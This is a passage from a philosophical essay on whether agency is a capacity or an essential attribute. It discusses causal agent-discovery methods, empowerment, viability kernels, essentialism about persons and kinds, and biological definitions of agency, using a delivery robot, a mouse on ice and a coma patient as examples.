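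- The experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to its position. Its rule now stops responding to the cheese as well, which shows that it had been responding because of what its choices could achieve.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow *terminal* if removing the goal's further effects leaves it in place and removing the choice's effects makes it disappear. Their algorithm labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and a utility if one runs out of it. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. A model without terminal arrows contains no agents.

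They prove that this procedure gives the right answer under strong assumptions. Every agent must choose optimally in every situation and always break ties in the same way, which few real mice do, and the experimenter must be able to impose any relationship between a variable and its causes. They acknowledge that the procedure mistakenly treats a person and a robot assistant as one agent if the two share a single goal.

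It matters for the capacity view that an arrow appears if *any* setting of the other variables brings out a response. Suppose the ice is so slippery that p = 0.5, so the mouse has the same chance of getting the cheese whatever it chooses. The experimenter can still vary the ice, find that the mouse's rule would respond, and conclude that the mouse has a decision to make. The mouse is like the tennis player who is miles from a court. It also doesn't matter that the delivery robot is idle at midnight, as long as the trials include times when it is switched on.

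The result for the wheelless robot is less clear. If the experimenter may refit the wheels as one of the interventions, the procedure could still find a decision in it. If not, the robot's choices don't affect where it goes, and the procedure will find none. In a later post, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind *Discovering Agents*, use "agent" more narrowly. They grant that some people would call a completely paralysed person an agent, but reserve the term for goal-directed systems that act.

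### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat keeps switching it on whenever the temperature drops, so the room keeps getting colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent under their definition. However, its designers would probably have designed it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent under that definition.

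Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning. The learned policy is usually frozen after training, and it wouldn't adapt if its actions began to have different effects. Retraining in the altered environment would produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent and the policy generally doesn't. They admit that considering the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight that simple agents owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them.

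The frozen policy doesn't have the capacity to adapt, because by hypothesis it would stay the same. The larger system, which includes the designers, may have it if the design process is still going on. A company that updates its thermostats whenever customers complain can respond to a new kind of heater, and it keeps that capacity over a weekend when nobody is working. If the designers died forty years ago, it is still true that they would have built a different thermostat for a different heater, but that is a fact about what would have happened in the past, and nobody is left who could respond now. A standing capacity has to belong to something that exists, so in this case the larger "agent" explains why the thermostat suits its job but doesn't show that anything still has a capacity to adapt.

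Lewis's requirement of an intrinsic basis, which isn't part of Kenton and colleagues' definition, supports the same conclusion. If a technician rewrites the delivery robot's software whenever its wiring changes, the capacity to adapt belongs to the robot and technician together, and the robot alone is no more adaptable than the thermostat.

This is awkward for the capacity view, because a robot with a frozen policy might not be an agent even while it delivers parcels without a mistake. Anyone who wants to count it as an agent must either accept a weaker test or treat the robot and its manufacturer as a single agent.

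However, some systems with frozen parameters can adapt. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) build on Kenton and colleagues' definition. They say a system has functional agency only if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. They exclude the thermostat, but they say large language models have a kind of adaptation that uses the conversation so far without changing the model's parameters. Similarly, the delivery robot's software might include a routine that compares the turns it commands with the turns the robot makes, and corrects for any difference. Such a robot could pass the wiring test without retraining. The capacity to adapt would belong to the robot itself, even while it was switched off.

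How quickly adaptation happens can also determine whether an individual or its lineage has the capacity. MacDermott and colleagues contrast a person who notices the cold and puts on a coat with a species that may grow warmer fur over evolutionary time. An individual fox can't evolve thicker fur, so if the adaptation happens through evolution, the capacity belongs to the lineage.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as changing a policy. The robot with the correcting routine could be following one unchanging rule all along, "if left commands have been turning you right, send right commands instead", which covers both ways of wiring the motors. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Kenton and colleagues leave undefined what makes a variable a mechanism, and the same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism variables. Their algorithm finds an agent in only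 one of the two drawings.

This objection seems to apply to the robot. If a modeller treats the wiring as something the robot can observe within a trial, the robot's correction is just another action. If the modeller treats the wiring as a mechanism that stays fixed for many trials, the correction is a change of policy. The robot is the same under both descriptions, which is a problem for anyone who wants the adaptation test to reveal a capacity that the robot either has or lacks.

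### Five outcomes at a crossing

The other proposal does not require identifying a goal. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a general measure of how good a situation is for an agent. They noticed that money, social status and mobility in the board game Othello all give whoever has them more options. Their measure, empowerment, is how much influence an agent could have over what it later perceives.

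They treat the agent's actions as messages that travel through the world to its own sensors. Let A be the action and S′ the later state of the sensors. The mutual information between them is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

where H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the action. If the uncertainty falls a lot, the action makes a large difference. Empowerment is the largest value this quantity can take:

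E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′).

Here p(a) is the probability of each action, and the maximum is over every way of assigning those probabilities. The probability of each later state given each action, p(s′ | a), describes how the agent's body and surroundings respond, and it stays fixed during the maximisation.

Suppose the delivery robot is at a crossing. It can take any of four streets or stay where it is, its commands always work, and its sensors can tell the five outcomes apart. When the world responds without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the robot can reach, so the robot's empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, get the same figure for an agent on an open grid that can move one square in four directions or do nothing. With two moves, that agent can reach 13 squares,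 and its empowerment rises to log₂ 13, or about 3.70 bits.

| Robot at the crossing | Information its actions transmit | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Picks all five options equally often | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Stays half the time, otherwise picks a street at random | 2 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Always stays | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Has lost its wheels | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A robot that always stays put transmits no information through its actions, because the outcome is certain in advance. Its empowerment is still 2.32 bits, because empowerment is a maximum over possible actions, not observed ones. *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), explains that the calculation assumes a controller that is free to act, whatever its actual strategy. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026)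 applies a version of the measure to people who can react to events as they happen. There too, the policy that achieves the maximum is used to score the person's situation, not to predict what the person will do.

Removing the robot's wheels reduces its empowerment to 0, even though it can still issue five different commands, because all of them now have the same result. Klyubin and colleagues make the same point about an agent with a hundred actions whose results it can't tell apart.

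So empowerment is like a capacity in that a system can have it without using it, but it is much less stable than a general ability. In a maze that Klyubin and colleagues tested, one-step empowerment varied from 1 bit to 2.32 bits depending on where the agent stood. Clamping the robot's wheels reduces its empowerment to 0, as removing them would, although a clamp only masks the robot's ability to move. Empowerment is also 0 at midnight if the motors have no power then, unless the calculation allows for switching the robot on.

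The mouse on the ice shows how much the two proposals can differ. With p = 0.75, the mouse's choice gives it only about 0.19 bits of empowerment over its position, wherever the cheese is. With p = 0.5, its empowerment is 0, but its choice would still count as a decision under the adaptation test, because the experimenter can change the ice.

Salge and colleagues also define average empowerment, which weights each state's empowerment by the probability of that state. This average is closer to a general ability, but not quite one. If the robot spent its working day at crossings like this one, and was switched off with no empowerment from ten at night until seven in the morning, its average would be 15/24 × 2.32, or 1.45 bits. Switching it off an hour earlier would lower the average without changing the robot.

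### Room to act without anything choosing

Suppose someone wipes the robot's software but leaves its battery, motors and wheels working. If the actions in the calculation are motor settings, each setting would take the robot to the same place as before. Its empowerment would therefore still be 2.32 bits, even though it has no software left to choose a street.

This follows from the definition. The software mattered because it determined which actions the robot would take and how often, and the maximisation replaces those frequencies with whichever ones transmit the most information. Klyubin and colleagues ask readers to imagine an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions. This is fine for comparing the situations an agent might be in, because that comparison already assumes there is an agent. But if positive empowerment were enough to make something an agent, a radio-controlled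 car with a camera would be one even with nobody at the controls.

Software sometimes affects empowerment because it is part of the body's response. If the actions are commands such as "take the second street on the left", the robot needs software to turn them into motor settings, and wiping it would bring empowerment to 0. But if somebody erased only the part of the software that selects commands and kept the part that carries them out, empowerment would still be 2.32 bits. Empowerment therefore measures how much room a system has to act, and does not establish that anything is choosing.

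### Being a lasting system and making a difference

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, draws a distinction that might answer this objection. *Agenthood* is the existence of a system that persists, has a boundary, and has resources to use for its actions. *Agency* is the difference those actions make to what happens outside the system. Tsiokos measures agency by a form of empowerment that counts only the sequences of actions a system has enough resources to carry out, but also requires agenthood. On this account, 2.32 bits would not by themselves make the robot an agent.

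Part of the test for agenthood is the *viability kernel*, the largest set of safe states within which a system could remain indefinitely. To find it, one starts with all the safe states and removes any state from which no action the system has the resources to take is certain to keep it in the set. Removing some states may leave others without such an action, so one repeats the step until no more states need to be removed.

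For example, suppose a simplified delivery robot uses one unit of charge to move one block or to wait for the same length of time. Reaching the charger refills the battery, and anywhere else the robot is safe as long as its battery isn't empty. A robot three blocks from the charger with two units left is safe for now. But its next step will leave it with one unit and at least two blocks to go, and the step after that will empty the battery. The procedure removes the state with one unit left, and then the state with two. The remaining states are all those in which the robot has at least as many units of charge as blocks to the charger.

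Tsiokos tested the distinction in a small simulated world shaped like a ring, where a system can move, suffer damage and spend resources on repairs. In one comparison, removing repair reduced the viability kernel from 64 states to none. Turning off a different feature, which made the order of left and right moves matter, kept the kernel at 64 states but reduced median empowerment from 1.66 to 1.12 bits. So a system can lose influence without losing its capacity to persist, at least in a world this simple.

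However, the viability kernel doesn't exclude the wiped robot, because it requires only that a suitable action exist, not that the system would take it. When the robot is two blocks from the charger with three units left, it is inside the kernel because it could reach the charger, even though it never will.

Tsiokos has another test, which does depend on a particular policy. It groups together states that look alike from outside, runs the policy for a few steps, and checks whether the groups behave like stable objects. The score is the proportion of groups that fail. In one experiment, it was 1 for a policy that ignored internal damage and 0 for a policy that repaired it. The test connects agency with what a system does to maintain itself. But stability is not evidence of choice, since a parked car is stable too. In the comparison of 64 states and none, the version without repair scored 0,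 lower than the full version's 0.33. Tsiokos would still exclude the version without repair because its kernel is empty.

A better reply follows from a warning elsewhere in the paper. If a clock determines what happens next whatever the system does, and a modeller mistakes the clock's setting for the system's action, the system appears to have 1 bit of empowerment when it has 0. Tsiokos therefore requires an action to be something the system controls. By the same reasoning, the wiped robot's motor settings are not its actions, because nothing in the robot controls them, so its empowerment is 0 after all.

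This is probably right about the wiped robot, but it means we must already know what a system controls before we can calculate its empowerment. Tsiokos acknowledges that the account takes the available actions as given, and that a system with high empowerment may still be aimless. The adaptation test could supply some of what is missing. If someone swapped the wires to the motors, a robot with a working correction routine would change the commands it sends, but the wiped robot would not, even though its wheels could still carry it down any of the four streets.

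## Agency as an essential attribute

When a mechanic wipes a delivery robot's software, the robot loses its capacity to act. On the capacity view, the robot still exists but is no longer an agent. On the essence view, if being an agent was part of what the robot was, the robot may no longer exist, and only its machinery may remain.

Whether this follows depends on what someone means by calling agency essential. The claim has at least three readings (the labels are a reconstruction):

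- On the *individual reading*, this particular thing could not exist without agency.
- On the *kind reading*, the thing belongs to a kind whose members are by nature agents, and an impaired member still belongs to the kind.
- On the *definitional reading*, agency itself has an essence, and a correct definition states the conditions that are necessary and sufficient for it.

Suppose a dog falls into a permanent coma and loses its agency. If it was essentially an agent in the individual sense, it ceased to exist at that point, even though its heart is still beating. In the kind sense, it is still a dog and so still belongs to a kind of agent. A definition of agency would help us decide whether the dog is an agent, but it would leave open whether the dog could exist without being one, just as the definition of "bachelor" leaves open whether a bachelor could still exist after marrying.

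### Necessity and what a thing is

On the modal account of essence, an object's essential properties are exactly those it must have if it exists. Kit Fine objected to this account in *Essence and Modality* (1994), using the example of the set whose only member is Socrates. If Socrates exists, he must belong to that set, so the modal account makes belonging to it one of his essential properties. But we can say what Socrates is, namely a human being, without mentioning sets.

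Having Socrates as a member, however, is part of what the set is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Socrates must belong to the set and the set must contain him, so necessity can't explain why only the second fact tells us what something is. Another of Fine's examples is that Socrates is necessarily distinct from the Eiffel Tower, which doesn't tell us what Socrates is either. *Essence and Modality* (2024), a later article that shares its main title with Fine's, lists five reasons of this sort for thinking the modal account too broad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Essential vs. Accidental Properties*, Dunn had discussed such examples in 1990.

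It is unclear how many philosophers ever held the modal account. Readers often attributed it to Saul Kripke and Alvin Plantinga, but both denied in personal communication that they had held it. Many writers of their generation used "essential" to mean "necessary", which is harmless if everyone knows that is what they mean.

Something might be unable to exist without agency even though agency is no part of what it is. Aristotle gives a similar example in the *Topics*. Every human being can learn grammar, and nothing else can, but this ability is not part of what a human being is. Perhaps anything with a mind rich enough to be a person's could also direct its own thoughts and movements. Every person would then have to be an agent, but only because agency follows from having such a mind, which is more basic.

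A property may also be essential to a thing without being necessary to it. Penelope Mackie and Jessica Leech have recently questioned whether a thing must have all its essential properties. If they are right, a robot could be an agent by nature and still exist after losing its agency. Fine would reject this, because he accepts that a thing's essential properties are necessary to it.

### An argument that proves too much

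There is a quick argument for the individual reading. Necessarily, all agents are agents. The robot is an agent. Therefore, the robot is necessarily an agent.

The mistake is easier to see in symbols. Let □ mean "it is necessary that" and let Ax mean "x is an agent". The first premise is

□∀x(Ax → Ax),

which says that in any possible situation, whatever is an agent in that situation is an agent in it. The argument needs

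∀x(Ax → □Ax),

which says that whatever is in fact an agent would have been one in every possible situation. (Strictly, every situation in which it exists.) The first is trivial, and the second is a substantial claim that doesn't follow from it.

W. V. Quine's example of a cycling mathematician shows why the quick argument fails. Suppose that mathematicians are necessarily rational and that cyclists necessarily have two legs, ignoring the one-legged people who do cycle. If the argument worked, a man who was both a mathematician and a cyclist would be necessarily rational and necessarily two-legged. But he could lose a leg in a crash. He would then stop being a cyclist in the example's sense, but he would still exist.

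Quine drew the more radical conclusion that it makes no sense to ask whether the man himself, apart from any description of him, must be rational or two-legged. Similarly, he might say that the robot must be able to act if we think of it as a courier, but needn't be if we think of it as so many kilograms of metal and plastic. It would then make no sense to ask whether wiping the software destroyed the robot itself, apart from either description.

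Defenders of essences reply with an example about numbers. Mars has two moons and could have had one, so it isn't necessary that the number of Martian moons is greater than one. But it seems to make sense to ask whether that number itself, two, could have failed to be greater than one, and the answer seems to be no. This reply is good for numbers but less helpful for robots, because most people have no firm opinion about which changes a robot could survive.

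Anyone who holds the individual reading therefore needs a reason that doesn't come from the word "agent". Kripke's work suggests a form of argument. If we know by reflection that everything belongs to its basic kind essentially, and we learn by observation that Socrates is human, we can conclude that he is essentially human. A parallel argument about agency would have to show that "agent" names a basic kind, as "human" may, and not something a thing can take up and drop, like "cyclist".

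### Persons, animals and permanent coma

Lynne Rudder Baker's account of persons is probably the strongest case that some individuals could not exist without something close to agency. In *Persons and Bodies* (2000), she argues that a person essentially has a first-person perspective, which in its full form is the ability to think of oneself as oneself, without using a name or description. She holds that a body constitutes a person roughly as a piece of marble constitutes a statue. The body and the person are in the same place and share most of their properties, but they are not identical, because the body could exist without any first-person perspective.

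A first-person perspective isn't the same as agency, so we need another premise to connect them. One candidate is that a being with such a perspective can also form intentions about what it will do. A woman who resolves to give up smoking has to think of herself as the person who will go without cigarettes. If the premise is true, persons are essentially agents of a reflective sort.

Baker doesn't require a person to be using the first-person perspective all the time. In *When Does a Person Begin?* (2005), she distinguishes "in hand" capacities, such as an assembled hammer's capacity to drive nails, from remote ones, such as the capacity a separate head and handle have to do the same. A person in dreamless sleep still has the capacity for a first-person perspective in hand.

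Now suppose an injury has destroyed the parts of a man's brain that he would need to wake. His body still digests food and fights infection. For Baker, the person has ceased to exist, and only the organism that used to constitute him remains. He has ceased to exist because of the damage to his brain, not because the coma is permanent. If doctors kept a healthy man under anaesthetic until he died, he would never think or act again either, but he would exist until his death because the anaesthetic would only mask his capacities.

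Eric Olson disagrees about the injured man. In *The Human Animal* (1997), he argues that each of us is an animal, and that "person" names a phase an animal can go through, as "child" does. On this view, the injured man has stopped being a person but still exists. Olson compares "person" with an invented category, "locomotor", which covers anything that can move itself about. Crabs and cars are both locomotors, but the word describes what they can do, not what they are. A crab that became paralysed would stop being a locomotor but would still exist.

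Olson also argues that Baker's view implies too many thinkers. If a person and an animal sit in the same chair and share a brain, it is hard to see why the animal isn't thinking too, which would make two thinkers. Baker replies that they aren't two separate thinkers, because the animal thinks only by constituting a person who does. This reply depends on whether constitution can unite two things that closely without making them one thing.

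The coma can't settle the dispute, because both sides accept the same medical facts. They agree that the organism is alive and that nothing in the bed can form an intention, but they disagree over whether something has ceased to exist. Relatives' remarks can support either side, since they may say both that he is in a ward on the third floor and that they have already lost him.

Olson's comparison seems more persuasive for agents in general than for persons. "Agent" covers dogs and bacteria, and perhaps companies and robots, so it looks much like "locomotor". Baker can accept this, because she claims only that persons are a basic kind. The individual reading may therefore be true of people, because they are people, but not of most other agents.

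### Members that fall short of their kind

Michael Thompson's *The Representation of Life* (1995) supports the kind reading. It examines how we describe living things in sentences such as "the domestic cat has four legs". Thompson thinks such sentences describe a life-form, rather than all or most of its members. A three-legged cat doesn't refute the sentence about cats, and it can be true that the mayfly breeds shortly before dying even if most mayflies die before they can breed. He also thinks these sentences let us evaluate a life-form's members. If the domestic cat has four legs and this cat has three, then this cat is defective in that respect.

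We can extend this to agency by saying that human beings make plans and act on them. The man in the permanent coma doesn't. Because he is human, he has lost something that belongs to his form of life. An oak tree doesn't make plans either, but nothing is wrong with it. On the capacity view, neither of them can plan, but that doesn't by itself explain this difference.

But it doesn't follow that the man can still act, just as "the cat has four legs" doesn't imply that a three-legged cat has four. On Thompson's pattern, the man belongs to a kind of agent but is a defective member of it because he lacks the capacity to act. We can still legitimately call him an agent if we mean the kind of being he is, but this doesn't contradict the capacity view, which denies only that he can act.

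The kind reading doesn't entail the individual reading either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it may be essential to the species *cat* that all its members are animals, without any particular cat being essentially an animal. To conclude that a particular cat is essentially an animal, we also have to assume that it couldn't have belonged to a different kind. This assumption is plausible for cats, but much less so for a general-purpose computer on wheels, which its owner could convert from a courier into a mobile advertising screen.

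### Three conditions for a minimal agent

Theoretical biology offers a definition of agency and a reason to think that some agents would not exist without it. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) start from a description they hope nobody will dispute: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in an environment. They draw three conditions from this description, which they consider necessary and together sufficient for agency.

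To meet the condition of *individuality*, a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on. A living cell avoids this regress because it makes its own membrane.

*Interactional asymmetry* requires the system to be a source of activity. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider measuring this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird is acting even though it lets the wind do most of the work. They also consider looking for statistical evidence that changes in the system come before changes in its surroundings. But apart from a split second at the start, somebody who dives off a cliff moves much like somebody who falls off it. They settle on the idea that an agent modulates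 its interaction with its surroundings, which they express with three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q.

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike. In the third, the system changes some of those conditions, p, during some interval T. When the diver pushes off, she changes these conditions from those of standing on rock to those of falling freely. An agent must be *capable* of such changes at certain times, but need not always be making them. This part of the definition resembles the capacity view.

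The last condition is *normativity*. What the system does must be able to succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. Planets can't fail to follow the laws of nature, but a bacterium can fail to find food. Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to several examples:

| Interaction | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Follows its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
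| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Water passing through a cell's membrane by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| A person's Parkinsonian tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A mother warming her kitten | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the fourth row, the system under examination is the kitten. These verdicts concern particular interactions. The kitten isn't the agent of its being warmed, but it may be an agent five minutes later when it pounces on a piece of string. The full definition accordingly says that a system is an agent *for* a particular interaction with its environment. (Abel and colleagues, who build on this account, argue that whether a system meets such conditions also depends on a frame of reference.)

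### What an organism can lose and still exist

To find out whether agency is essential to such a system, we can ask what happens when it stops meeting each condition. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, describes a simplified protocell, a precursor of living cells, that is useful for this purpose. It runs on three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste, and M is a membrane molecule. One round turns one A and one F into two As, one W and one M. The membrane keeps the reactions together, and the reactions replace the membrane as it decays. If B makes M too slowly, the cell falls apart. So in a sense B *ought* to react at a certain rate, and this standard comes from what the cell needs to keep going, not from an observer's wishes. Since the molecules are continually replacing one another, Barandiaran concludes that the cell's identity over time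 lies in its organisation and not in its matter.

If the reactions stop for good, the membrane decays and the organisation disappears. The cell then loses its individuality, and it also loses its norms, because these came from the requirements of maintaining that organisation. On this account, a cell that has permanently stopped acting no longer exists, although its molecules do.

An organism that loses the power to modulate its surroundings may still exist for a while. If a bacterium's swimming apparatus jammed and it could no longer adjust what passes through its membrane, its metabolism might continue for a time in a favourable enough broth. It would still be an individual with needs of its own, like the cell undergoing osmosis, but it would not be acting. Barandiaran and colleagues think that organisms sooner or later have to regulate their exchanges with their surroundings, so this bacterium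 will probably die soon, but it has not ceased to exist just because it can't act.

So these biological accounts make self-maintenance essential to an organism. Agency requires something more, which an organism could lose while still maintaining itself. Neither paper puts it this way, but it seems to follow from the definition, which separates being an autonomous system from modulating an interaction. The individual reading is therefore a little too strong even for bacteria, although in harsh conditions an organism that stopped acting would soon die.

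Frozen bacteria make the matter harder. Microbiologists can keep them in a freezer for years, and they feed and divide again once thawed. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a frozen snapshot of an autonomous system pictures only "a dead organization", because such a system consists of processes that no single instant can contain. But if we applied the remark to literal freezing, a bacterium would stop existing when frozen and perhaps exist again when thawed. It seems more sensible to say that it existed throughout, with a structure from which its processes could restart. But then existing as an organism requires only the capacity for self-maintenance, and the frozen bacterium begins to resemble a switched-off robot.

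A man in a permanent coma still meets the conditions for agency at one level, because his cells pump ions and his body may regulate its temperature. Barandiaran and colleagues expect most natural agents to be autonomous on several scales at once, including the metabolic and the neural, so they can say that he has lost one form of agency and kept another. This helps explain why Baker and Olson can both seem right. The organism that Olson identifies with the man still maintains itself, but the reflective agency that Baker associates with the person is gone.

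### Why the robot might fail the conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency, at least where survival requires interaction, but not necessary. Some readers wrongly take them to require metabolism. Habits or patterns of brain activity that sustain one another might also form an autonomous system, and so might something artificial.

Barandiaran is more doubtful about existing robots. In a footnote, he says that they depend on people for their design and continued existence, and that external constraints fully determine them. Dependence on others can't be the whole problem, because a kitten depends on its mother and a patient on a ventilator depends on the hospital. *Defining Agency* also allows that agents may need a community to develop and survive.

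A better reason is that the robot's parts don't sustain each other. In an autonomous system, each process depends on at least one of the others and would run down if isolated from them. If the owner removes one of the robot's wheels and stores it in a cupboard, the wheel will still work in ten years. On this account, the delivery robot isn't an autonomous individual even in the middle of a delivery, so later damage can't take that status away.

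### A law that plays the part of "I"

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, try to meet the same three conditions without relying on metabolism. They want to explain what starts an action. Tracing a movement back from muscles to motor neurons to cortex gives no obvious place to stop. They suggest that the action starts with a law that operates at a higher level of the system and plays the part of "I".

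Suppose a system contains two networks that compute functions X and Y. The strengths of the connections in the networks fix these functions, so neither function can change unless something physical changes. The system's goal takes the form of an equation, such as XY = YX, which says that applying the functions in either order gives the same result. For an input d, the error is

(XY − YX)(d),

and the lower level adjusts the connections to make the error smaller. Meanwhile a separate law, P, can replace the equation with a different one. P sets the goals, and the lower level pursues them. Without P the equation would stay the same for ever, and Ohmura and colleagues argue that the higher level would then add nothing to what the physical level already determined.

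They also think hardware differences matter to agency only if they affect how the system functions. If so, a robot with the right P could be an agent. But their claim to satisfy the three conditions depends on changing them somewhat. They set aside how a system draws its own boundary, which was the point of the individuality condition, and concede it isn't yet clear how a system would arrive at *meaningful* goals. P may also be less independent than they say. The system has to store the current equation somewhere, and a critic could treat that store and whatever updates it as more of the same physical machinery.

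Even if the model is right about what agency is, it doesn't determine what could lose it. Ohmura and colleagues assume that a system that includes the "I" is an agent. If an engineer deleted P from such a machine, the lower level could keep pursuing the last equation it had received, so the machine would survive the loss of its agency. If "the agent" instead meant the "I" itself, deleting P would destroy the agent, yet the equations are the same on both interpretations.

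### Why inescapable is not the same as essential

Some philosophers hold that people can't avoid being agents, which sounds like saying that they are essentially agents. Christine Korsgaard, in *Self-Constitution* (2009), says that human beings are condemned to choice and action. Even someone who decides to stay in bed and do nothing has made a decision. Korsgaard uses this to explain why certain standards bind everyone. If acting commits us to some standards, and we can't avoid acting, we can't avoid those standards.

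David Enoch objected in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). He imagined someone who doesn't mind failing to be an agent and is content to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be built into agency. He asked why this person should care about the standards of agency. Trying to checkmate the opponent may be part of playing chess, but that gives people a reason to try only if they have a reason to play. Enoch thinks this holds even for a game we can't leave.

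Luca Ferrero replied in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009) that agency differs from chess in two ways. It has the widest jurisdiction of any enterprise, because anyone who plays chess, or gives it up on purpose, is already acting. It is also closed under its own method of assessment. We can ask whether chess is worth playing without playing it, but asking whether agency is worth having involves weighing reasons, which is something agents do. The shmagent therefore can't raise the objection from outside agency. Enoch can still insist that being unable to stand outside a practice doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to comply with it, and this part of the dispute remains open.

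Whichever side is right, this kind of inescapability doesn't make agency essential. Ferrero's argument is about people who are deliberating. It supports the claim that, necessarily, anyone who asks whether to be an agent is one while asking. It doesn't follow that anyone who asks is necessarily an agent, just as it doesn't follow that the cycling mathematician is necessarily two-legged. Similarly, the fact that nobody can truthfully say "I am not speaking" out loud doesn't make anyone essentially a speaker. People can also lose their agency without choosing to or weighing any reasons, for example through a blow to the head.

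Being essentially an agent also does not require inescapability in Ferrero's sense. It could be true that a wolf could not have existed without being an agent, even though no wolf has ever wondered whether to continue being one.

### Is there one thing for the definition to define?

The definitional reading assumes that agency has a nature that people could discover. An essay on an online AI safety forum disagrees, arguing that agency isn't a natural kind, meaning a category that reflects how the world is rather than what interests us. Gold is a standard example of a natural kind, whereas weeds are grouped by our interests. The essay says that people are tangles of impulses, emotions and habits, and that many AI systems are just as messy. Calling them agents is a useful summary, but the label can mislead us when we apply it to unfamiliar systems.

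The essay's main concern is an ideal that often accompanies the concept of agency. If agency is a natural kind, people may conclude that *real* agents maximise a single measure of value and that human beings are poor examples. The usual argument for this ideal is that someone with inconsistent preferences can be led to pay for a series of exchanges that leaves her back where she started. The essay replies that someone who has no ranking between being a good writer and being a good lawyer can still avoid this trap by refusing every exchange that isn't a definite improvement.

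Several readers objected. One asked which notion of a natural kind the writer meant. This reader attributed to Quine the view that a concept qualifies if it is useful in science, and by that standard agency seems to have as good a claim as many concepts in biology. A stricter standard might exclude those biological concepts too. The same reader said that maximising value has to do with rationality, not agency. Another thought that evolution makes agency a natural concept for any organism that moves, senses and manipulates things. A third replied that the word has many senses with little in common, and that something can be an agent in one sense but not in another.

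The objection about rationality seems right, since the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues don't mention maximising anything. That leaves the essay's claim that agency has no clear boundary. If that is true, no single definition will fit every agent, though biologists might still define one sort of agency precisely. The claim does little to weaken Baker's or Thompson's view, because Baker's basic kind is persons and Thompson's kinds are forms of life.

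In the discussion, the writer said the argument came from Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. Parfit held that once we know all the facts about how somebody's body and mind at one time relate to those at another, there is no deeper fact about whether it is the same person. If agents are like this, someone who knows that the robot's hardware is intact and its software is gone may have nothing left to find out.

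### Does wiping the software destroy the robot?

People who think there is something left to find out can borrow an argument about statues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a wax statue called Goliath and the lump of wax that composes it. They weigh the same and are in the same place, and we can suppose that they came into existence together. But if the wax melted, the statue would be destroyed and the lump would survive, so they seem to be two things.

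To apply this to the robot, we can call the assembled hardware Machine. Suppose that something else, Courier, comes into existence when the technician installs the software.

1. Courier is essentially able to act.
2. Machine is not essentially able to act.
3. So Courier is not Machine.

The second premise is secure, because Machine existed at stage A, before it had any software. The first premise assumes that Courier exists, which is what the individual reading has to show. Michael Della Rocca thinks that arguments of this form beg the question, and David Lewis thought them invalid. In Lewis's view, what a thing could survive depends partly on how we are thinking of it, so the property that one premise ascribes may not be the property that the other denies.

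The verdicts, assuming that what the robot does at stage C counts as acting, are as follows:

| Stage | Individual reading, if the robot is Machine | Individual reading, if the robot is Courier | Kind reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Assembled, no software | Exists, not essentially an agent | Doesn't exist yet | Disputed: an unfinished member |
| B. Software installed, never switched on | Same as A | Exists and is an agent | Member of a kind of agent |
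| C. Delivering parcels | Same as A | Exists and is an agent | Member |
| D. Switched off overnight | Same as A | Exists and is an agent | Member |
| E. Wheels removed, controller intact | Same as A | Exists, if being able to plan is enough | Impaired member |
| F. Software wiped after a year of service | Same as A | No longer exists | Impaired member |

If the robot is Machine, it may well be an agent from B to D, but only in the way that someone may be a cyclist, and wiping the software doesn't destroy the robot.

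On the kind reading, too, the robot survives. A broken clock is still a clock, and a delivery robot that can't deliver is defective in a way that a wardrobe that can't deliver isn't. But Thompson's account concerns living things, and extending it to robots changes where the standard comes from. A cat's form of life doesn't depend on anyone's plans for cats, whereas a delivery robot is supposed to deliver because its makers intended it to. This also explains the odd difference between A and F in the last column. We call the robot unfinished at A and impaired at F because of what people have done with it and what they mean it to be.

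The mechanic destroyed something only in the Courier version, and that version has a problem if the owner has a backup. If he restores the software the next morning, either Courier has come back after a night of not existing, or a new courier has replaced it and can't tell that it is new. If he also installs the backup on a second machine, there are two equally good candidates for being Courier, and they can't both be it. The owner probably won't worry about any of this. He will say that somebody wiped his robot and that it is working again, and by "his robot" he will mean Machine, whose serial number will be on the repair bill.

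## Agency as the highest level observed so far

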